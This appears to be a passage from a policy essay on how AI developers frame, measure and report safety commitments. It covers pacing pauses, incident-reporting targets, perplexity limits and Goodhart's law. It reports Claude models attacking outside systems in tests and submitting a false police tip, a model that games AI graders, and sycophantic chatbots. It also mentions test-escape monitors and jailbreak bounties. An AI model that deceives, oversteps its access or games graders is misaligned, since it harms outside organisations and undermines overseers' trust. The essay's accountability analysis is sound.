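Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

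The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
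| 60–90-day wait after every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it applies to one training run while other research continues. The wait does more because it applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Lifland is also highly uncertain about the longer wait and thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

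Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, so the length of the delay is only part of what matters. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

After writing that AI can be built safely, Amodei makes one larger promise in brackets, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic would realise this and then stop. The trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, so outsiders could never show that it had happened. Anthropic could improve the promise by listing in advance some results that would change its mind, such as failing to remove deceptive behaviour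 from a model after a year of trying.

The table sets these texts against the parts of a stop condition.

| Text | Event | Who determines it | What stops | Evidence to resume | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A suitable rival is close to AGI | Not stated | Competing with that rival | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic's policy before Version 3.0 | A model reaches a level before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Development and deployment | Safeguards in place, but largely undefined for higher levels | A rival lacks equivalent safeguards |
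| OpenAI's proposed limits | A model reaches a threshold, not yet set | Not stated | Progress past the threshold | Adequate safeguards | Not stated |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic decides to raise its standards | Anthropic | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest | Other research continues |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Using the model to make future models more capable | None, since the wait ends after 14 days | Safety, security and alignment work |

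The most complete of these was Anthropic's old policy, which is the one it gave up because of the cost of acting alone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can reduce the risk of falling behind by making its promise to stop conditional on what its rivals do. An unconditional promise is easier to check, because outsiders have to watch only one company, and that company can't use its rivals' actions as an excuse for breaking it. But a company that fears falling behind will probably promise very little unconditionally. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

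Conditional promises can be worth very little too. Anthropic made a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches described in June as one "that never has to be kept". If a promise requires every rival to join, one company can release all the others by refusing.

The default also matters. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Williams and Freund explain that under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about rivals, the two policies might often lead to the same safeguards. When the information is poor, strong safeguards stay in place only under the old policy. Some commitments in the current policy also apply when Anthropic "can be confident" that other relevant developers are following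 its recommendations, so it is committed to less when it is in doubt about a rival.

Conditional promises to pause can also fail because neither side has to move first. If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their promises forever without pausing. They can avoid this by agreeing that the pause starts once both have signed, which everyone can see, rather than once one of them has paused. Many treaties similarly take effect once enough countries have ratified them.

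A company could apply this to Amodei's waiting period:

"This promise takes effect 30 days after at least four of the six companies on the attached list have signed it. Each signatory will then wait 60 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. During the wait, it may use up to 5% of its computing power to run the model for safety research. An auditor the signatories choose jointly will inspect their computing records and publish a monthly list of those that complied. If a signatory is not on the monthly list, the others may shorten their waits to 14 days until it complies again. No signatory will wait less than 14 days, whatever anyone else does."

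Readers could apply this without guessing at anyone's intentions. If only three companies sign, nobody has to wait, and everyone can see which three refused. If a fourth signs and then cheats, the others can relax their waits but can't abandon them. The attached rules would still have to define "frontier model", and a company could train slightly smaller models to fall outside it.

The 5% allowance deals with a weakness in Anthropic's current wait, which exempts safety work without limiting how much is allowed. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable. An auditor would find that line hard to police but computing power easier to measure. Some capability research might still pass as safety research, but it could use no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

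The promise would also depend on tools that the companies may not have yet. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them, because the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. And a list of six American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project recommends an unconditional pause in AI research as soon as possible, a strong effort to negotiate such an agreement, and a slow resumption only if China seems determined to race regardless.

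Amodei calls a pause both "infeasible and undesirable", so it is unclear what Anthropic would do if the other companies and China agreed to one. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. If his only objection is that rivals won't join, Anthropic could sign a promise today to pause if they do, and it would give up almost nothing by signing. If he would oppose a pause even with everyone in it, no condition about rivals would make Anthropic stop, and Anthropic should say so in its statement of aims.

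## Choosing measures, targets and dates

A company could keep every promise to stop and still benefit no one. To know whether it is making progress, it has to choose something to measure.

People who evaluate public programmes often describe a programme's work as a chain. Inputs are what an organisation uses, such as money, staff time and computing power. Activities are what its staff do with them. Outputs are what the activities directly produce, and outcomes are the changes in the world that follow.

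In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during security tests, in environments that should have had no internet access. In Anthropic's response, engineers' time was an input and their work on monitoring was an activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one output, a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human. Another output was a search of 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Neither output shows whether Claude attacks fewer outside organisations, which is the outcome that matters to them.

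Readers would learn little about how rare such accidents are by dividing the four models in that headline by the 481 million transcripts, unless they also knew how many of the runs could have reached the internet.

Developers have understandable reasons for reporting the early links, such as spending and outputs. They control their own spending and can count their outputs within days, while outcomes may take years and have other causes. If attacks by AI agents fell next year, it might be because the targets had improved their security. Reporting the early links also nearly always makes a developer look good, since developers are rarely criticized for searching too many transcripts. A developer should still report these links because they help explain why an outcome changed, but its aim should name the outcome.

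### The logical framework

Aid agencies faced the same problem decades ago, when they could easily count the wells they had dug but not the children who stayed healthy as a result. In 1969 consultants designed the logical framework, or "logframe", for the US Agency for International Development. It is a table with a row for each level of a project, from activities up to the final goal. Each row pairs an aim with an indicator, a source of evidence and the assumptions that have to hold. A developer might fill in one row like this:

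| Aim | Indicator | Source of evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm from our own agents | Outside organisations that our agents break into, damage or send false information to, per million runs with internet access | Transcripts searched by an outside auditor; reports from the organisations affected | The search finds most incidents; agents can't hide what they do; the average incident does no more harm than before |

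The indicator is a rate, which is fair to a company that runs more agents each year. But a company that ran ten times as many agents and halved the rate would harm five times as many organisations, so it should publish the total as well.

The assumptions column is the easiest to neglect and probably the most useful. Anthropic's new program watches for models that try to escape from a test or unexpectedly get internet access. To rely on the program to reduce harm, Anthropic would have to assume that harmful actions usually begin in one of those ways. One of Anthropic's own incidents began differently, because the test gave the model internet access on purpose.

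### A target for finding and reporting incidents

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

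According to the police account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, 81 in all. The police rounded this down to a "two-month delay" and called it "unacceptable". A Japanese report, ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police say they met the company that day, which may explain the difference.

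A company that wanted to shorten this delay would need more than an indicator. A usable target has seven fields:

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | Days from an agent's action to the company's notice to the organisation affected |
| Baseline | The starting point | 81 days, from one case in July 2026 |
| Value | The level to reach | 10 days at most (7 to find the incident and 3 to report it) |
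| Date | When the target applies and when to judge it | Incidents from July to December 2027, judged on 31 December 2028 |
| Data source | Whose records count | Transcripts that the company copies to an auditor, and the affected organisation's records |
| Tolerance | How large a miss is acceptable | One incident in ten, rounded down, may take up to 30 days |
| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of security, by name |

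The indicator should define an incident as any false statement to an outside organisation, or any access or change to its systems that the organisation hadn't allowed, whatever instructions the AI had been given. If Anthropic counted only actions that broke its instructions, it could leave out the false tip. It had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

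Response time should be measured from when the agent acts, because a company can respond very quickly to a problem that it took weeks to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors used a stolen access key to reach Claude models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would be an excellent result if measured from discovery, but the route had been open for several weeks.

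One case is a weak baseline, and 81 days is not especially slow in Anthropic's record. Anthropic dates the earliest of three other incidents to April and began the search that found them on 23 July, so finding that one took at least 84 days. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked another organisation's machine in January. Anthropic disclosed that attack in September, more than 200 days later. A company drafting this target should calculate the delay for every incident it knows about.

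The company should also avoid using the median as its only summary. If it reported nine incidents after two days and a tenth after 200, the median would be two days, even though one organisation had waited more than six months. The tolerance in the table limits both how many incidents may be reported late and how late those reports may be. Because the number of exceptions is "rounded down", a company with only six incidents gets none, as one in ten would be 0.6 of an incident.

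The example sets the judgement a year after the period ends because incidents that take a long time to discover matter most. A judgement made on 1 January 2028 would leave out a December incident that the company didn't discover until March.

Anthropic took nine days to give notice, but it could meet a three-day limit by sending a short warning first and finishing its technical checks later. An organisation with a false murder tip in its records would probably prefer that.

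### How perplexity works

Delays are easy to measure in days, but AI capability has no agreed unit, so any developer that wants its duties to grow with its models' abilities has to find one. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity. OpenAI also wants to use it to set part of its limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that the company has tracked this measure for years.

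Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, so the model's score is e^1.386, or 4, the same as if it had picked at random from four equally likely tokens each time. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would score 1.

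OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, which can be converted to perplexity only if the base of the logarithm is known. The base is almost certainly e, because OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that developers minimise in training. Developers normally measure this loss with natural logarithms, as the software company ZeroEntropy explains. With base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, so a target that uses log-perplexity should state the base.

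The table converts OpenAI's figures. The scores in the last two rows come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared, according to OpenAI |
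|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI uses on open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions, one after another |
| Models OpenAI expects to build | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

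Pachocki also credits GPT-2 with writing the first consistently coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 with learning a task from a few examples, but gives neither model's score on this dataset.

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a model that could hold a conversation and one that could answer questions mathematicians had failed to answer for years. Nobody could have predicted the second ability from these numbers. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not even be testing for the next ones.

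The strongest reason to use perplexity is that a company can't set a limit on an ability nobody has thought of, but it can stop at a perplexity score and look for new abilities before going further. Ordinary tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models score near the maximum, while developers can calculate perplexity for a model of any strength. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for limits on the pace of AI, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

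### What perplexity misses

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's full list of weaknesses. A serious one is that perplexity doesn't capture any progress made after pretraining. A model can do far more when it reasons step by step before answering, but its perplexity stays the same.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from other kinds of training. The research group Epoch AI similarly finds that AI capabilities began to improve faster at roughly the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023, it could have kept building much more capable models until late 2025 without reaching it.

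Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Taylor and McCoy, who propose a correction, say this creates systematic differences in perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 250 for each. If one model splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that answered open maths problems, and it comes entirely from how the page was split. Dividing each total by the number of characters on the page would give both models the same score.

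The same problem may affect OpenAI's comparison of its own models, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so uncorrected scores could make the later models look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because the dataset is small.

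OpenAI keeps that dataset, a fixed sample of its internal code, out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other companies train on different mixtures of data, so a rival's model could do badly on this code and still be better at biology. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports. But Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

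PYMNTS also cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. An average can hide a single disastrous mistake. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to each correct token in a thousand-token calculation, for a log-perplexity of 0.105. If it gives only 1% to one crucial digit, its log-perplexity rises only to 0.110, but the model will probably get the whole calculation wrong.

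Perplexity also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a series of limits spaced 0.05 apart would allow larger and larger leaps, so the gaps between limits should shrink as scores fall.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by setting limits only on its own models. Mowshowitz thinks how one company's scores change over time matters most at first. The developer could write: "We will score every new base model on the same dataset, using natural logarithms and dividing by the number of characters. Within 30 days of finishing pretraining, we will publish the score and the results of a fixed set of tests on the finished model." The tests would measure some of the progress that perplexity misses.

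Perplexity measures capability, not benefit or safety, however well it is corrected. The cybersecurity abilities that appeared below 0.8 help both defenders and attackers of computer systems. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, concludes that OpenAI's latest model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and that most user feedback has been negative. Yet OpenAI's scores had improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A statement of aims can sensibly use a falling score as a reason for stricter safeguards, but it should never count it as progress towards benefiting humanity.

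### Goodhart's law

Pachocki could observe a link between perplexity and intelligence partly because no company had yet lost anything by scoring well. That would change if low perplexity triggered expensive duties. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this happens.

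The regressional form of Goodhart's law can occur without any bad behaviour. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score. If luck typically moves a score by two points (one standard deviation), the winner will score on average about 3.7 points above its true level. Choosing the highest score selects for luck, so the advantage should disappear on a fresh test.

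In the extremal form, a pattern that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Users generally give higher ratings to a warm and encouraging chatbot, and up to a point they are right to. But a developer that trains its model very hard for high ratings may end up with one that praises terrible business plans.

The causal form occurs when a developer tries to improve an outcome by raising a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. A company might notice that satisfied users have longer conversations and train its model to keep people talking. If satisfaction was causing the long conversations, users will spend more time and be no happier.

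In the adversarial form, someone works out how to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. With AI, the model itself can do this. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Companies can also game their measures, and the target for reporting delays would tempt them to. An old incident counts against a company only if somebody finds it, so managers could improve their results by ending the search of old transcripts. Simple counts of incidents are misleading for the same reason. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, as Anderson notes, but a company that disclosed none might have looked less hard.

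The usual defence is to publish several indicators that are hard to game at the same time. Along with its delays, the company could report the share of its agents' transcripts it had searched. If the delays fell because the company was searching a smaller share, readers would see both numbers fall.

A measure that the company can't see in advance is harder to game. An auditor could plant 20 fake incidents in the transcripts without telling the security team when. If the team found 18, it would probably be finding about 90% of similar real ones, so nine real incidents found would suggest about ten in total. For perplexity, an outside body could keep a secret dataset. A model whose score improved much more on the company's dataset than on the secret one would have learned little beyond the test.

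Even good measures become less useful over time, so a developer should plan to replace them every few years. Replacing a measure can also hide a bad result, so the developer could publish results on the old and new measures side by side for at least a year. Readers could then see whether the new measure leads to a different conclusion.

### Measuring benefit to the public

Most current data on what the public gets from AI describe outputs, and price is the simplest. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as available for $20 a month, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. That is $240 a year, which is 0.6% of a $40,000 income but 22% of the income of someone who lives on $3 a day. Anthropic says it wants everyone to share in AI's benefits. It could turn this aim into an indicator by publishing the percentage of the world's adults for whom its best public model costs less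 than 1% of income.

Developers can also count discoveries. This works especially well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, so readers would rarely disagree about whether a model had solved a problem. The count doesn't show who will benefit or when, and some solutions may have no practical use for decades.

Users' opinions come closer to measuring an outcome. The negative feedback on Astra is informative, but people who post about a new model are not typical users. A company could instead ask a random sample of users every three months whether its model had helped them with something that mattered. This survey would still miss people who don't use the model, such as the Philadelphia police officers who had to deal with its mistakes.

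The hardest part is working out what would have happened without AI. For narrow benefits, a company can do this by offering a year's free access to applicants chosen by lottery and comparing them with those who missed out. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who find a better job within the year, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, which any large AI company could easily afford.

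But in such a trial, a transfer can also look like a benefit. If the winners got jobs that the losers would otherwise have got, the trial would show a clear gain although nobody had created any extra jobs. The company could detect some of this by choosing whole towns by lottery and comparing total employment. It still couldn't measure the effects on prices, politics or workers in other countries. It should list these effects as unknown in its results, because a reader who sees no figure may assume the effect is zero.

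## Reporting results and changing the text

A company that chooses good measures can still mislead readers by deciding what counts as success after the results arrive, or by changing the goal. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached public deadlines in 2026, so readers can compare what each company said beforehand with what it later reported.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for making its AI safer. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress toward these goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments." It can therefore miss a goal without breaking a promise, as long as it reports the miss.

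The Roadmap began with eight goals. Anthropic later added two security projects and two policy proposals, for a total of twelve. Anthropic (2026) logs changes on the Roadmap page, with 12 entries between 2 April and 19 October. A separate archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the original wording of closed goals. The table shows the position in late November.

| Goal | Original deadline | Result |
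|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Work out what extreme security would require (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
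| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Uphold Claude's constitution more systematically | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Match outside hackers at getting past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
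| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic reported four goals as completed and two as "broadly achieved", one of them after a postponement. It retired one goal, and five are still open. This is a good record, and much easier to follow than most companies', but Anthropic assessed all the results itself.

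Some of the grades depend on a goal's detailed wording. In the summary of its data goal, Anthropic promised an analysis and new goals based on it. The detailed wording allowed it to announce instead that it wasn't setting new goals, which it did on 5 May. It explained that it was already working on a major data project and that another deadline wouldn't help. The grade "Completed" is correct under the detailed wording, but someone who had read only the summary would have expected a new goal.

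Anthropic postponed Phase 1 ten days before the deadline, which is better than postponing it afterwards. It wanted to use the resources for more general security improvements, and it had come to doubt that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it may have changed its mind as a result of the delayed work.

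In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal, while the archive lists it as "Completed". Phase 1 was supposed to produce an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reports that it made the inventory and tested how much the extra security would slow its staff, but it gives no estimates of cost or time. It also went beyond Phase 1 by building prototypes. A reader could reasonably grade the goal as either met or partly met, so Anthropic should have listed what was missing when it wrote "broadly".

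The log is also useful in small disputes. In May, the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) gave 15 September as one of the new deadlines for the moonshot projects. In July, the company changed this to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. Without a log, the change would look suspicious, but the entry for 5 May had already given 30 September.

The next deadline is 15 December 2026, when the proposal on embedded evaluators is due. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with much more access than usual. The proposal has to cover their funding, the access they need and how to protect their independence. The log had no result for this goal in late November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes some relevant experience with a team from METR, which the company began giving employee-like access in October. On 30 November Amodei published what he called an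 early outline of possible legislation, which covers both evaluators and the pace of AI. If Anthropic counts that essay towards the December goal, readers can check whether it covers funding, access and independence. The January goal is easier to meet, because Anthropic can either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to.

### A goal met early and a goal retired

Anthropic pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method at least as good as all of them combined at defeating its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It would judge this by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027.

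Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the submissions to bounties that the company ran from 20 April to 11 September. Anthropic finished this work 87 days early. It made 24 comparisons, using eight questions for each of three generations of filter. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks or months.

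This result is fairly convincing because Anthropic had described the test months earlier. However, the February goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only the filters against biological weapons. Beating the best submission also might not mean beating all the submissions combined, since each person might find different weaknesses. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which could clear up both points. Anthropic should also report how many of the weaknesses it has fixed, because attackers may build similar systems.

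The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic withdrew the goal "in its current form" and explained what had happened to each part. Anthropic didn't grade the parts, but the table shows one way an outsider might grade them.

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Possible grade |
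|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done | Met |
| Check a representative sample of training data against it | Ran the check at first, then stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed | Partly met |
| Assess models' behaviour, partly by studying what happens inside them | Done, with evidence of both kinds in recent publications | Met |
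| "Thoroughly" test its own arguments that its models are aligned | Tested them, but less extensively than intended | Partly met |

Readers would have learned much more from "two parts met and two partly met" than from "retired". Anthropic was candid about the details, but it explained only one of the two shortfalls. It stopped the data check because of evidence, including a later check that, like the first, flagged nothing. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had hidden some bad examples in the data to see whether the check caught them. Anthropic gave no reason for doing less testing than it had intended. In the Roadmap, it promises to try to avoid weakening goals "because we simply can't execute", so readers need to know whether that happened here.

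Anthropic had also reworded this goal in July. The original wording gave it 90 days from any relevant internal update to publish a new version of the constitution. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic revised the constitution internally on 1 March and deployed the first such model on 1 August, it would have had to publish by 30 May under the original wording, but would have until 30 October under the new one.

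There is a good argument for this change, since the public version should describe the models people are using. But Anthropic called it a clarification, and it is more than that because it can add five months to a deadline. The log entry also doesn't specify which wording applies to internal updates Anthropic made before July.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). The Information called a similar statement by Jakub Pachocki "very specific". The date was specific, but "intern-level" could mean anything from tidying data to running an experiment alone.

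The description became a little clearer in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". The post defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some tasks that would take "a skilled researcher a few days". That task length matches the March description, so OpenAI didn't invent the whole definition after seeing the results. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten might qualify.

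The post contains a lot of data, most of it about how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | How long agents run | Whether they achieve anything |
| More than $600 a day for the median researcher | The computing that agents use, at the prices customers pay | The value of their work |
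| A record number of experiments per active experimenter | Activity | Whether the experiments were useful, and the effect of having more computing power |
| Higher success rates from January to July | Whether agents did what researchers asked, as judged by OpenAI's own AI classifier | Tasks with an uncertain outcome |

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first figure as three days of research "output" for every human day, but OpenAI called it effort. If four agents each spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug, they add four agent-workdays of effort but no output.

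The success rates come closest to testing the goal, but leaving out uncertain outcomes can change them substantially. Suppose agents succeed at 50 tasks and fail at 20, and the classifier labels another 30 uncertain. The published rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Eight hours is one working day, and the post's text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, which would show whether OpenAI had met its definition.

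OpenAI may well have built something that deserves to be called an intern. Before the deadline, Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But Brown works for OpenAI, and the company bases its claim only on its own measurements.

To its credit, OpenAI published several facts that weaken its story, including that agents do very little high-level planning. It was similarly open about its safety restrictions. In the week after it tightened the rules for using Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. Publishing only the first figure would have suggested a dramatic slowdown.

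OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and there is still time to define it properly. It could write:

"By 31 March 2028, our best system will complete at least 20 of 40 unpublished research projects, each of which took our staff one to three months. People may answer the system's questions but may not correct its work. Researchers from three universities will choose the projects and judge the results, and will count any unclear result as a failure."

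The numbers are debatable, but OpenAI should settle them before it knows how the system performs.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI handled an older goal much worse. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later and never provided the 20%, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

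The promise was also smaller than many people thought. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people assumed it covered a fifth of everything OpenAI would use over the next four years, and OpenAI was slow to correct them. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years. A fifth of what it had secured would be 20 units for the whole period, while a fifth of everything it used would be 300 units, 15 times as much.

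Computing power is an input, so OpenAI could have reported on this promise every quarter with a single percentage. Outsiders couldn't work out that figure and had to wait for people to talk to journalists. A promise of resources should therefore always come with a date for publishing how much the company has used.

The four-year deadline runs out in July 2027. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Closing the team responsible for a goal leaves nobody responsible for reporting the result, so a company that does this should either name who is taking the goal over or announce that it has given up on it.

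### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

A company can also change its overall purpose, usually with much less publicity than a missed deadline. OpenAI's non-profit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the US tax authority can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

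| Tax year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The original aims to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It describes OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and also mentions helping the world build safe AI, spreading the benefits widely and evenly, and sharing plans openly. |
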